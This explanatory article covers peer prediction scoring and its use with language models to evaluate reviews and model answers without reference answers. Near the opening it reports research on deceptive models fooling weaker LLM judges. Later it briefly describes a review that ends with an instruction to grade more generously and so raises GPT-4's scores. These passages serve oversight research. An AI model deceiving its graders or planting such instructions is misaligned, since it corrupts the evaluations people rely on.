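# Peer prediction scores for evaluating and training language models

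## What is peer prediction, and why use it on language models?

Peer prediction scores reports when nobody has a correct answer to check them against. It scores a report by how well it helps predict another report on the same question. For instance, a restaurant review scores well if reading it helps someone predict what the next diner will write. Researchers at Harvard and the University of Michigan developed the method for human raters in the early 2000s. For most of the time since then, it suited only simple reports, such as star ratings and multiple-choice answers. Since 2024, researchers have used language models to compute the scores for free text. They have also begun to score language models' answers this way, hoping to tell honest answers from deceptive ones without an answer key.

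### Reports that nobody can check

Paying for honest reports is fairly easy when the truth comes out later. An employer can pay a weather forecaster according to how well the forecasts match the weather. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004; published in *Management Science* in 2005) lists situations where this fails. There may be no objective outcome, as with the quality of a meal. The outcome may exist but stay private, like how often a product breaks down in its owners' homes. It may depend on the report itself, since an admissions committee member with a veto can make her own negative rating come true. Or it may arrive too late to matter to the person reporting. A rater in such a situation has little reason to make an effort, and she may have reasons to distort her rating, such as kindness or fear of retaliation.

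Reviews of scientific papers fit this description. An editor can see that a review is long and fluent, but would have to redo the work to tell whether the reviewer followed the proofs. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024) add in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* that language models now produce plausible reviews at almost no cost, so editors can no longer use length, grammar and relevance to filter out empty ones. Asking other people to grade the reviews doesn't solve the problem, because someone then has to motivate the graders.

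The questions a language model answers can be too hard for its grader to check. The usual grader is an LLM judge, a language model that reads an answer and rates it. A judge much weaker than the model it grades is easy to fool. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) found that judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. The paper proposes replacing the judge with peer prediction.

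In a talk on the paper, Qiu and colleagues explained the idea with a puzzle about how many turns a circle of radius 1 makes when it rolls once around a circle of radius 3. The answer is 4, because the trip around the larger circle adds a turn, but most people say 3, the ratio of the radii. The people who set this question for the American SAT exam in 1982 also got it wrong. A layperson who cannot do the geometry can still ask everyone in the room what they expect the others to say. Someone who knows that the answer is 4 can foresee that most people will say 3, while someone who believes it is 3 has no reason to expect a 4. The layperson can therefore learn who is better informed without judging any of the answers. This works only if people answer honestly, which the puzzle does not ensure.

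### How the original method works

Paying raters for agreeing with each other, which is the most obvious way to use a peer, can encourage them to report falsely. Miller and colleagues give the example of an eBay buyer who has a bad experience with a seller whose record is excellent. She still expects the next buyer to have a good experience, so if she is paid for agreeing with that buyer, she will report a good one.

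Their own method runs as follows.

1. Each rater forms a private signal, meaning her own impression of the item. The signal depends on the item's true quality, with some error.
2. The raters and the organiser who pays them share a prior. Before anyone looks at the item, they hold the same beliefs about how often items are good, and about how often good and bad items produce each impression.
3. The rater reports a signal, true or false. The organiser combines it with the prior, using Bayes' rule, and obtains a probability for each report that a chosen peer might give.
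4. The peer's report comes in, and the organiser pays the first rater according to the probability that the forecast gave to it.

The rater never has to forecast anything. She says what she saw, and the organiser turns it into a forecast on her behalf.

The payment in the last step needs a formula that pays the most for an accurate forecast. One such formula is the log scoring rule, which pays a forecaster the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. Suppose she believes that an event has a 68% chance. With base-2 logarithms, which measure the score in bits, she expects to earn -0.904 if she states 68%, -1 if she states 50%, and -1.166 if she states an overconfident 90%. The scores are never positive, but the organiser can add a constant to every payment, or multiply all of them by the same positive number, without changing which report pays the most.

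Miller and colleagues show that other formulas, such as a quadratic one, also work. But the quadratic rule needs the probability of every report the peer could have made, while the log rule needs only the probability of the report she did make. This difference hardly matters for star ratings, but nobody could list every possible written report, so the log rule is the better choice for text. Its drawback is that the log of a probability near zero is a very large negative number, so a single unlikely report can outweigh the rest of a score.

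If the peer reports honestly, the rater gets her highest expected score by reporting honestly too. The organiser uses her report to forecast the peer's report on her behalf, and the log scoring rule gives the highest expected score to the forecast she really believes. Only a true report produces that forecast. This requires different signals to lead to different forecasts, which they do except by coincidence.

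### Two reviewers and one paper

Suppose a paper is equally likely to be sound or unsound, and two reviewers each judge it correctly 80% of the time, making their mistakes independently. If I judge the paper sound, it is sound with probability 0.8, so my peer will also say "sound" with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Reporting my verdict therefore raises the organiser's forecast that my peer will say "sound" from 0.5 to 0.68.

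A forecast of 0.5 scores -1 bit whatever the peer reports, so we can measure every score as a gain over that. If I report honestly, my peer agrees with me 68% of the time. Each agreement scores log2(0.68/0.5) = +0.444 bits and each disagreement scores log2(0.32/0.5) = -0.644 bits, for an average of +0.096 bits.

If I skip the reading and always write "sound", the organiser forecasts 0.68 every time, but my honest peer says "sound" only half the time, and I average -0.100. If I read the paper and write the opposite of my verdict, the peer contradicts me 68% of the time and I average -0.296.

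The gains are small, but the organiser can scale them. At $1,000 per bit, reading the paper and reporting honestly is worth about $196 more than writing "sound" without reading it. Miller and colleagues use this scaling to make reading worthwhile, since a large enough multiple of the score compensates a reviewer for any amount of effort.

Paying for plain agreement would also have worked here, since a reviewer who finds the paper unsound expects her peer to find the same. It stops working once one answer is much more common than the other. In Miller and colleagues' example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, a good one pleases 85% of buyers, and a bad one still pleases 45%. A displeased buyer puts the probability that the next buyer will be pleased at 0.54, so she would claim to be pleased if she were paid for agreement. Under the log rule, an honest report earns her -0.69 on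 average, slightly more than the -0.75 she would get for a false one (using natural logarithms).

### What the score measures

The quantities +0.444 and -0.644 are values of pointwise mutual information (PMI). The PMI of two reports x and y is log P(y given x) minus log P(y), which is how much seeing x raises the log probability of y. Its average over many cases is the mutual information, which measures how much two sources of reports reveal about each other. For the two honest reviewers it is 0.096 bits. It would be 1 bit if they always agreed and zero if their verdicts were independent. Subtracting log P(y) doesn't change my incentives, because my report doesn't affect how likely my peer's report was beforehand.

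*An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) proves that the match in the example holds in general. When the probabilities are correct, the average gain in log score from an honest report equals the mutual information. The paper uses this to explain why lying does not help. By the data processing inequality, altering a report cannot add information about the peer. If I soften my verdict, replace it with a coin toss or write the same thing every time, my only information about my peer is still my own signal, so my report cannot give the organiser more information about my peer than the signal does, and it usually gives less.

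Reversing the verdict is an exception. A reader who knew of the reversal could undo it and lose nothing. The organiser in the example does not know, and takes the report at face value. The average gain therefore splits into what the reports reveal and what the misreading costs:

| What I do (honest peer) | Information in my reports, bits | Cost of misreading, bits | Average gain, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
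| Report honestly | 0.096 | 0 | +0.096 |
| Always say "sound" | 0 | 0.100 | -0.100 |
| Reverse my verdict | 0.096 | 0.392 | -0.296 |

Mutual information is symmetric, meaning that x provides exactly as much information about y as y does about x. This seems at odds with the circle puzzle, where the better-informed person can predict the others but they cannot predict her, and Qiu and colleagues describe their score in much the same terms. But the people in the puzzle make their own predictions. When a third party with correct probabilities reads both reports, each report helps it predict the other equally on average, so two participants alone would tie.

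Telling better-informed reviewers from worse-informed ones takes a larger group. If three reviewers are right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time, the information each shares with the other two adds up to 0.192, 0.184 and 0.029 bits, respectively. These totals rank the reviewers correctly, though the top two are close. The better-informed reviewer scores higher because she shares more information with the group as a whole. If the scorer's probabilities are wrong, the symmetry between two reviewers' scores can break, but this argument doesn't show which reviewer would score higher.

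### Honesty is one equilibrium among several

All the gains so far assumed an honest peer. Under this method, honesty by everyone is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent expects to gain by changing only its own strategy, given what it knows. A scheme with this property is called incentive compatible. Other equilibria may also exist, so incentive compatibility doesn't guarantee that agents will be honest.

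In the two-reviewer example, dishonest reports can score as well as honest ones or better. Suppose my peer writes "sound" on every paper. I gain 0.444 bits per paper if I do the same and lose 0.644 if I write "unsound", so once we both write "sound", neither of us has a reason to change. We each earn more than four times what we would by being honest, without reading any papers. If we instead both reverse our honest verdicts, our reports match exactly as often as honest ones would, and we earn the same 0.096 bits that honesty earns.

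*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) lists every equilibrium for reports with two possible values. There are always between seven and nine, and the honest one typically doesn't earn the highest reward. The two-reviewer example meets the paper's conditions for having all nine. In some of these, the reviewers randomize, for example by always reporting an "unsound" verdict truthfully but reporting a "sound" one truthfully only about 74% of the time.

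Kong and colleagues also propose a fix, in which the organiser chooses the scoring formula carefully and fines each rater whenever all the *other* raters give the same report. The fine doesn't depend on the rater's own report, so it doesn't change her incentives, but it makes the lazy equilibria unprofitable. The fix needs enough raters that honest ones will rarely be unanimous by chance. Two raters are never enough, but thirty are enough in an unfavourable case that they calculate. One answer must also be more common than the other, because otherwise a group that reverses every verdict looks the same as an honest group. Schemes that work without the prior are even more limited, since Kong and Schoenebeck prove that none of them can reward honesty strictly more than consistently swapping the labels. This weakness also matters for language models, because most of a group might lie together.

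Kong and colleagues describe an experiment by Gao and others on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, in which participants told the truth more often for a flat fee than for peer prediction payments. The task took almost no effort, and participants learned only the payoffs, not that honesty was an equilibrium, so the result may be weak evidence about a scheme whose organiser explains this. Still, people may not behave like the agents in the theorem, who work out their best strategy or are pushed towards it by training.

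### The missing probabilities, and what a language model supplies

Calculating the figure of 0.68 required knowing that half of all papers are sound and that reviewers are right 80% of the time. An organiser rarely knows such things. The method needs the joint distribution of reports, meaning how often each combination of reports occurs when everyone is honest, and for years this requirement was the main obstacle to using it. Miller and colleagues suggested estimating the distribution from past ratings. This suits a large website with a long history but not, in their example, a new grant programme on a subject that has drawn few proposals. A rater who knows more than the organiser may also distort her report to pull the organiser's forecast towards her own.

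Later researchers found two ways around the obstacle. One is to give the same raters many similar tasks and learn the pattern from their answers. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) in effect rewards raters by how often they agree on the same task, minus how often their answers agree across different tasks. The two reviewers would get 0.68 - 0.50 = 0.18, while a pair that always writes "sound" would get 1 - 1 = 0. If raters treat all the tasks alike, no equilibrium gives a higher reward than full effort and honesty, although there are still equilibria in which raters answer at random and earn nothing. The other way is to ask people to predict each other's answers. In the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, each person gives an answer and also estimates how the whole group will answer. People earn a bonus for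 answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted, and for accurate predictions. Prelec's proof assumes infinitely many people, but later versions relaxed this assumption.

Neither way extends to written text, as Lu and colleagues explain. Two reviewers almost never write the same review, so the organiser learns nothing from counting how often pairs of reports occur together, and no one can state a probability for every review that a colleague might write. A language model can come close to doing so, because it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. When the model is given a whole review, the product of the probabilities it assigns to the successive tokens is its probability for that review, and the sum of their logarithms is the review's log-probability.

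A language model can give a PMI for text by computing a review's log-probability twice, without and then with another review before it. Say the model gives the three tokens of "proof is wrong" the probabilities 0.02, 0.5 and 0.1, for a log-probability of about -9.97 bits. With another reviewer's complaint about a gap in the argument placed first, it might give 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, or -5.64 bits. The reviewer who made the complaint scores the difference, 4.32 bits, and the organiser needs neither past reviews nor forecasts from the reviewers to compute it. Lu and colleagues, who built the first mechanisms of this kind for written reviews, note the paradox that the richer form of report is easier to handle. Qiu and colleagues compute the same difference for language models' answers instead of reviews.

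Peer prediction might also let weak models act as graders. An LLM judge has to decide whether an answer is right, whereas a model that computes peer prediction scores only has to assign one answer a higher probability after reading another. It may be able to do this even on problems it could not solve. But the theory assumes correct probabilities, and in practice the probabilities are a language model's estimates. Lu and colleagues have to assume that the two are close. They call this assumption strong, and it is least likely to hold when a small model reads the work of a much larger one.

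## How can a language model score one written review against another?

Lu and colleagues built two scores for written reviews. Both keep the log scoring rule of the original method and use a language model in place of the prior. In the simpler one, the Generative Peer Prediction Mechanism (GPPM), the model reads the review to be scored and then gives a probability to a peer's review of the same item:

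GPPM score = log P(peer's review given scored review)

This is the PMI without subtracting log P(peer's review). That term doesn't affect incentives, and it cancels when we compare two reviews against the same peer's review.

A review can help predict its peer without containing any judgement of the paper. Most reviewers begin by saying what the paper is about, and anyone who has read the abstract can do the same. The Generative Synopsis Peer Prediction Mechanism (GSPPM) deals with this by also showing the model a synopsis, meaning a short public summary of the item:

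GSPPM score = log P(peer's review given scored review and synopsis)

Take again the peer who writes "proof is wrong", a text with a log-probability of -9.97 bits when the model has seen nothing else. Suppose that the abstract mentions a theorem, which raises the probability of the word "proof" from 0.02 to 0.08. Suppose also that a complaint about a gap in the argument already makes the topic clear, so that the abstract adds nothing to it. The scores in bits are then:

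| Scored review | GPPM | GSPPM |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | -9.97 | -7.97 |
| Restates the abstract | -7.97 | -7.97 |
| Complains about a gap in the argument | -5.64 | -5.64 |

Restating the abstract scores 2 bits more than an empty review under GPPM and the same as an empty review under GSPPM. The complaint scores 2.32 bits more than the restatement under both. Lu and colleagues prove a general version of this result for the guaranteed minimum gaps between scores. If the synopsis contains exactly what a lazy reviewer would learn, adding it shrinks the minimum gap between a careful review and an empty one but doesn't change the minimum gap between a careful review and a lazy one.

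### Three levels of effort

In the theory, a reviewer chooses how hard to work. With high effort, she reads the paper carefully and forms a full impression of it, the signal Xi. With low effort, she skims the paper and gets only part of Xi, perhaps an opinion of the writing. With no effort, she learns nothing. A careful reader in this model always knows everything a skimmer would know. Her peer's signal is Xj.

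The theorem also needs the language model's forecasts to be close to the truth. Lu and colleagues measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which in this setting is the average log score that a forecaster loses by using the model's probabilities instead of the true ones. They assume that this loss is at most ε, whatever the reviewer's honest, careful review says. If the peer reads carefully and reports honestly, a reviewer who does the same then has at least the following lead in expected score:

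| What she could do instead | Her lead from being careful and honest |
|---|---|
| Read carefully, report falsely | -ε |
| Skim, report anything | I(Xi; Xj given the low-effort signal) - ε |
| Skip the paper, report anything | I(Xi; Xj) - ε |

Here I(Xi; Xj) is the mutual information between the two signals. The version in the middle row measures how much a careful reading reveals about the peer's review to someone who already knows what a skimmer knows.

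The proof compares a lower bound on the honest reviewer's expected score with an upper bound on the skimmer's. An honest, careful reviewer gives the model everything she knows, so her expected score is at most ε below that of the best possible forecast from Xi. A reviewer who has only skimmed cannot, on average, beat the best possible forecast from what she learned by skimming. Her text can only change the model's forecast, and the log scoring rule gives the highest expected score to the true probabilities. This upper bound holds however bad the model is, but a bad model lowers the honest reviewer's score, possibly to below the skimmer's.

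The organiser turns scores into incentives by paying a fixed sum per bit. Suppose a careful review shares 10 bits with its peer, skimming would capture 7 of them, and ε is 1 bit. Careful reading costs the reviewer $100 of effort and skimming costs $10. Lu and colleagues' formula divides the extra cost of effort by the extra information and takes the larger of $90/3 and $100/10, which gives a rate of $30 per bit. Careful, honest reviewing is then an approximate equilibrium, in which nobody can gain more than $30 (the rate times ε) by doing something else. Raising the rate to $45 per bit would remove any gain from skimming, but the most that a careful reader might gain by misreporting would also rise to $45, so a higher rate cannot make up for a poor model.

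It is hard to know how large ε is for a real review, because measuring it would require the true distribution of reviews. But the losses add up over tokens. A model that loses an average of 0.05 bits per token loses 10 bits over a 200-token review, which is as much information as the two reviews share in this example, so the guarantee would be empty. Lu and colleagues test experimentally whether the scores behave as the theory predicts, without relying on the assumption.

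### Getting a probability out of a model

The direct implementation uses the raw reviews. Lu and colleagues used Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta with public weights. They told the model in the prompt that it was the second reviewer of a paper and showed it the review being scored. They then added up the log-probabilities the model assigned to the tokens of the peer's review.

Raw text contains shortcuts, which are features such as topic and writing style that help predict the peer's review but have nothing to do with the quality of the scored one. If the scored review contains a fluent summary of the paper, the model assigns a higher probability to the peer's summary. If the scored review is formal and well organised, the model assigns a higher probability to similar prose in the peer's review.

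Lu and colleagues therefore tried a version with preprocessing, in which another model first rewrites both reviews in a standard form. For scientific papers, they used GPT-4 to turn each review into a list of one-line judgments that begin "The reviewer appreciates", "criticizes", "questions" or "suggests", leaving out summaries and details of the paper's content. In one of their examples, a reviewer had written that the paper's problem was already solved and cited a textbook exercise. GPT-4 reduced this to a criticism of the paper for addressing a problem that is already well understood. The rewriting removes the shortcuts, but it also removes the textbook reference, which shows that the reviewer knew the subject. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and say that the rewriting prompt needs adjusting for each task.

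Both of these versions need token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. In the black-box version, GPT-4 instead reads the rewritten lists and grades each of the peer's judgments from -3 to +3, according to how strongly the scored review contradicts or supports it. Each step stands for a factor of two, so +1 means the scored review makes the judgment about twice as likely, and +3 means at least eight times as likely. The sum of the grades estimates the PMI in bits.

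The estimate is crude. In an example from Lu and colleagues, GPT-4's grades for nine judgments add up to 14, which would make the peer's review about 16,000 times more likely. That figure treats the judgments as independent, but two of them are complaints about the same plots, and GPT-4 cited the scored review's remarks about figures as support for both. The sum also ignores everything the peer could have said but didn't. The grades therefore may not match any real probability distribution, and the limit on an uninformed reviewer's score no longer applies. A review full of vague complaints might get some credit when compared with almost any peer's review.

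### Damaged reviews

Lu and colleagues tested the scores on two sets of reviews. The first had 911 reviews of 300 papers submitted to the 2020 edition of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference that publishes its reviews. They chose that edition because reviewers rarely used AI then. The second had customer reviews from Yelp for 1,000 restaurants, with about 200 reviews each.

In each test, Lu and colleagues drew two reviews of the same item and scored one against the other. They then damaged the scored review and scored it again against the same peer. They did this 500 times for ICLR and 1,000 times for Yelp, using three kinds of damage: swapping in a review of a different item, deleting every other sentence, or deleting every other line from the rewritten list of judgments.

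The table gives the average drop in GPPM score. The percentages are estimates of how often the original outscores the damaged version. They are calculated from the published means and standard deviations, assuming that the changes in score are roughly normally distributed. The paper's plots of these changes are bell-shaped. The drops in the two columns are on different scales, but the percentages can be compared across columns.

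| Damage | Token probabilities after rewriting | Black-box version |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR, review of another paper | 20.8 (84%) | 4.5 (70%) |
| ICLR, half the sentences deleted | 5.1 (63%) | 1.7 (62%) |
| ICLR, half the judgments deleted | 8.9 (80%) | 2.2 (66%) |
| Yelp, review of another restaurant | 5.0 (68%) | 1.1 (58%) |
| Yelp, half the sentences deleted | 0.5 (53%) | 0.1 (52%) |
| Yelp, half the judgments deleted | 0.4 (53%) | 0.4 (56%) |

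All the averages move in the right direction, although the black-box result for deleted sentences on Yelp is not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The text of a review also carries much more information than its star rating or grade. Using a review of the wrong paper lowered the text score by one standard deviation, but lowered a peer prediction score computed from the numerical ratings alone by only a third of a standard deviation.

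On Yelp, though, deleting half of a review is barely detectable. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the reviews being short and varied. If one diner writes about the onion rings and another about the parking, neither review helps much in predicting the other, even when both are honest.

The black-box version also depends heavily on the model that does the grading. When Lu and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with Llama 2, the drop in score for a review of the wrong ICLR paper shrank from 4.5 to 0.8, and deleting half the sentences had no detectable effect. When they used Llama 2's token probabilities instead, it easily detected both kinds of damage, even in raw reviews and without help from GPT-4. This is some evidence that a model too weak to grade text can still score it by prediction, though with the raw reviews Llama 2 was probably responding partly to their shared topic.

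### Human reviews against machine reviews

In a harder test, Lu and colleagues gave each ICLR paper to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, asked for a full review, and put it in place of the human one. The peer's review was always human. The results for 500 pairs were:

| Score | Machine reviewer | Average drop | Standard deviation | Human review scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPPM, rewritten | GPT-3.5 | 10.0 | 19.3 | 70% |
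| GPPM, rewritten | GPT-4 | 2.9 | 20.5 | 56% |
| GSPPM, rewritten | GPT-3.5 | 9.2 | 14.2 | 74% |
| GSPPM, rewritten | GPT-4 | 5.4 | 14.7 | 64% |
| GPPM, raw | GPT-3.5 | 8.1 | 31.9 | 60% |
| GPPM, raw | GPT-4 | -0.5 | 31.7 | 49% |
| GSPPM, raw | GPT-3.5 | 13.8 | 23.7 | 72% |
| GSPPM, raw | GPT-4 | 12.9 | 23.6 | 71% |

The last column again assumes a normal distribution. For rewritten reviews, human reviews have the highest average on both scores, followed by GPT-4's and then GPT-3.5's, and adding the abstract helps most in distinguishing human reviews from GPT-4's.

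The results for raw reviews show why rewriting them is useful. GPPM on raw text was the better score at catching damaged reviews, but it could not tell GPT-4's reviews from human ones, apparently because GPT-4 summarizes the paper well.

Adding the abstract to the raw text separates human reviews from GPT-4 reviews most clearly, but I don't think this makes it the best measure of quality. It gives GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reviews almost the same score, and Lu and colleagues suspect that the score reflects the writing style the two models share. If so, it would reward a machine-written review for imitating human prose.

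### An average is not a grade

With 500 pairs, even a small average difference is statistically significant. The drop of 2.9 for GPT-4 under GPPM has a p-value of 0.0008, but the human review scores higher in only about 56% of pairs. Under GSPPM, it scores higher in about 64%. An editor who used either score to decide which of two reviews a person wrote would often be wrong.

This noise matters less for incentives, because a reviewer decides how hard to work before she knows which peer she will face, and the theorem concerns only her expected pay. But if the organiser scales the scores so that a careful review earns $100 more on average than submitting GPT-4's, the difference on any one paper has a standard deviation of about $275 under GSPPM and about $705 under GPPM. A reviewer who dislikes risk may find this unattractive, and one whose careful review scores lower than GPT-4's will probably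 think the scheme unfair.

Averaging over many reviews would help. If the comparisons were independent, a careful reviewer would need to review about 20 papers under GSPPM, or 135 under GPPM, for their average score to beat GPT-4's with 95% probability. Few people review 135 papers for one conference, but a language model can answer thousands of questions, so the method may be better suited to comparing models than to grading reviewers.

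Later work also suggests that the scores are weak as grades. In *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared several scores with human ratings of individual texts using rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The black-box version of GPPM reached 0.25 and 0.31 on two sets of student peer reviews, and less than 0.1 on news summaries and medical answers. On the peer reviews, four LLM judges reached between 0.46 and 0.63, and a token-based metric developed from GPPM reached 0.46 and 0.48.

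### Are machine reviews worse?

Lu and colleagues relied on the common view in 2024 that GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 and that both were worse than human experts, and did not have anyone grade the machine reviews. That view was probably right for single-prompt reviews by those models, but it no longer holds for machine reviews in general.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. Kim, Yoon and colleagues had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms from human and machine reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. A criticism passed if it was correct, significant and backed by enough evidence. GPT-5.2 worked as an agent with access to each paper's files and code, and 60.0% of its criticisms passed, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. Claude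 Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro scored about the same as the top-rated human.

The comparison somewhat favours the machines because the researchers told them to make at most five criticisms and to quote evidence for each. The human reviewers had no such instructions, and their reviews averaged nearly nine criticisms. The machines still made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human, and they had 16 recurring weaknesses that the humans did not share, such as poor knowledge of a subfield's conventions.

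Authors and reviewers seem to agree that machine reviews have become useful. AAAI, a large AI conference, added one machine review to each of the 22,977 papers it reviewed in full for 2026. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,834 survey responses about these reviews. Respondents rated the machine reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, most of all for finding technical errors. They rated the machine reviews worse for dwelling on minor issues and for making technical errors of their own. The survey was voluntary and the machine reviews were labelled as such, so the ratings may partly reflect people's attitudes to AI.

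A peer prediction score measures only how well a review predicts its peer, so it cannot measure this improvement directly. In Kim and colleagues' data, a single machine review included 27.1% of the points in a human review, and a second human review included 25.8%. If GPPM scores follow this kind of overlap, a current machine review would score about as well as a human one against a human peer. About a quarter of the machines' criticisms matched nothing that any human had raised, and these would add little or nothing to the score even when they were right.

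The peer's review may also be machine-written. Using a separate measure of overlap, Kim and colleagues found that pairs of machine reviews shared 21.0% of their criticisms, while pairs of human reviews shared only 3.1%. If most reviewers submitted machine reviews, a reviewer would probably score higher by submitting one too than by reading the paper herself. This resembles the equilibrium in which everyone writes "sound", except that the machine reviews contain some real information.

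Conditioning on the abstract would not prevent this, because the models read the whole paper. The organiser could instead use a model-written review as the synopsis, so that reviewers earn money only for content a model would not have produced. Lu and colleagues tested only abstracts as synopses.

Reviews that a language model writes from the abstract alone can now be hard to detect without synopsis conditioning. Xu and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 write such reviews for ICLR 2026 papers, and the token-based metric derived from GPPM did not score them significantly lower than the original reviews. Some of the original reviews may also have been machine-written by then.

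### Scoring against a text known to be good

If someone trustworthy has already written a good review, the organiser can score other reviews against it without worrying about what the peers are doing. Wu and Hartline (2024) do this in *ElicitationGPT* for university courses where students review each other's homework and the instructor also reviews some of it.

1. GPT-4 reads the instructor's reviews of many submissions for the same assignment and lists the points they raise, such as whether the base case of a proof is correct.
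2. It marks each instructor review as positive or negative on each point. The frequencies of these marks provide the prior.
3. It marks the student's review in the same way, with a third option for points the student doesn't mention.
4. A proper scoring rule, meaning one that pays best for true beliefs, compares the student's marks with the instructor's.

The rule gives a higher score for correctly reporting something unusual. Suppose only one submission in five gets the base case right. A student scores 1 for correctly saying that a submission gets it right, 0.625 for correctly saying that it doesn't, and 0.5 for not mentioning the base case.

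Wu and Hartline prove that honesty is the best strategy if GPT-4 reads the texts perfectly and each student is either certain about a point or knows nothing about it beyond the prior. They also prove that a student who hasn't looked at the homework cannot expect to score higher than she would by answering "I don't know", whatever she writes and however badly GPT-4 misreads it. Asking an LLM to grade the reviews directly gives no such guarantee. When Wu and Hartline did this with GPT-4, ending a review with an instruction to be slightly more generous raised the average grade by 0.10 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1.

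Wu and Hartline tested four versions of the score on three courses with 12 to 24 students each. The steadiest version ranked students similarly to the instructor's grades for the reviews, with rank correlations of 0.63 to 0.65. Direct grading by GPT-4 agreed with the instructor better in two of the courses (0.84 and 0.73) and worse in the third (0.43). In all three, however, the steadiest version agreed better with students' overall course grades than either GPT-4's direct grades or the instructor's review grades did. Wu and Hartline take this as a sign that the steadiest version is less noisy than the instructor, though the evidence is weak with so few students. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (2025) extends the approach by choosing a proper scoring rule that agrees with human preferences.

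Wu and Hartline also suggest that the black-box version of GPPM does poorly because it asks GPT-4 to guess how much one comment changes the probability of another. They instead count how often each point occurs in a set of similar reviews. Their method requires many reference texts on closely related items, which are available in a course with weekly homework but not at a conference on new research.

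## Can such scores rank language models without reference answers?

Scores that are too noisy to grade a single review may still rank language models well when averaged over hundreds of papers. Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), a group that includes Lu, tried this in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*. They call their score the Generative Estimator for Mutual Information (GEM). It is the PMI between a candidate's review and a human review of the same paper, after GPT-4o has rewritten both as lists of one-line judgments:

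GEM score = log P(human review given candidate's review) - log P(human review)

The average score over many papers estimates the mutual information between the candidate's reviews and the human ones. The human review used as the reference can be mediocre, as long as it contains some real information about the paper. A variant, GEM-S, also conditions on the abstract, as GSPPM does.

### Why an evaluation subtracts log P(y)

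The payment rule of Lu and colleagues omits the second term, the log-probability of the human review without the candidate's review, because it does not affect incentives. An evaluation that compares reviews of different papers needs to subtract it. Suppose candidate A's review raises the log-probability of a short human review from -60 to -50 bits, and candidate B's raises that of a long one from -200 to -170. Subtracting the second term gives A a score of 10 and B a score of 30. Without the subtraction, A would score -50 and B would score -170, so A would rank higher, mostly because its reference was shorter.

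The subtraction also makes a score of zero mean that the candidate's review doesn't help predict the human one. But when all candidates are scored against the same human reviews, the subtracted term is the same for each and doesn't affect their ranking.

The extra term can be harder to estimate. *PromptNCE* (Woodrow and Piech, 2026) asked language models to state the probabilities that make up a PMI, using three datasets where human answers supply the true values. In one dataset, 94% of people who saw the word "shove" answered "push", although "push" made up only 0.05% of all answers. On two of the three datasets, the main source of error was the estimate of an answer's overall frequency. GEM computes its probabilities from the model's token probabilities instead of asking the model to state them, so its errors may differ.

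GEM has a guarantee similar to GPPM's. It applies when one candidate's reviews are a noisier version of another's, meaning they could be produced by deleting or garbling parts of the better reviews without looking at the papers again. Given enough papers, the noisier candidate's average score can exceed the other's by at most ε, a bound on the error caused by the scoring model's inaccurate probabilities. Real models rarely differ in this way. If one model notices errors in proofs and another notices missing experiments, the guarantee does not rank them, because neither model's reviews are a noisier version of the other's.

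### Grades, damage and padding

Xu and colleagues first compared GEM with human grades. They used about 180 student reviews of 30 project proposals from a graduate machine learning course. The instructor had graded each review A, B or C. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, computed the probabilities. The rank correlation with the instructor's grades was 0.43 for GEM, 0.48 for GEM-S and 0.54 for GPT-4o as an LLM judge. Without the rewriting step, GEM's correlation was only 0.30. The best of the older metrics, which compare a text with its reference by wording, embeddings or probability, reached 0.16.

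This agreement with human grades is much weaker outside peer review. In the later *Scoring Rules!*, Xu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.14 for GEM on news summaries, compared with 0.40 to 0.48 for LLM judges. On medical answers, the correlations were 0.11 for GEM and 0.21 to 0.32 for LLM judges.

The other two tests used human reviews of 300 papers from ICLR 2023. One checked that the score falls when someone removes content from a review, and the other checked that it does not rise when someone rephrases or pads the review. The table gives the change in average score divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

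| Change to the review | GEM | GEM-S | GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete every other sentence | -0.40 | -0.41 | -1.29 |
| Delete, then let GPT-4o fill the gaps | -0.31 | -0.21 | -0.42 |
| Replace with a review written from the abstract alone | -0.19 | -0.57 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o rephrases it | -0.06 | -0.05 | +0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 rephrases it | -0.11 | -0.11 | +0.10 |
| Add fixed, empty sentences | -0.06 | -0.07 | +0.10 |

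The judge was better at noticing missing text, but it preferred a fluent review that a model wrote from the abstract alone to a real review of the paper. Unlike GEM, it also gave higher marks for padding and rephrasing.

At least part of this robustness comes from GPT-4o's rewriting, which can remove the padding before the text reaches the scoring model. When Xu and colleagues used Llama 3.2 90B for the rewriting instead, padding raised the GEM score by 0.14 and Llama's rephrasing raised it by 0.12, slightly more than they had raised the judge's marks. GEM's correlation with the instructor's grades also fell to 0.27. Padding cannot add real information about the human review, but it can raise GEM's estimate of that information.

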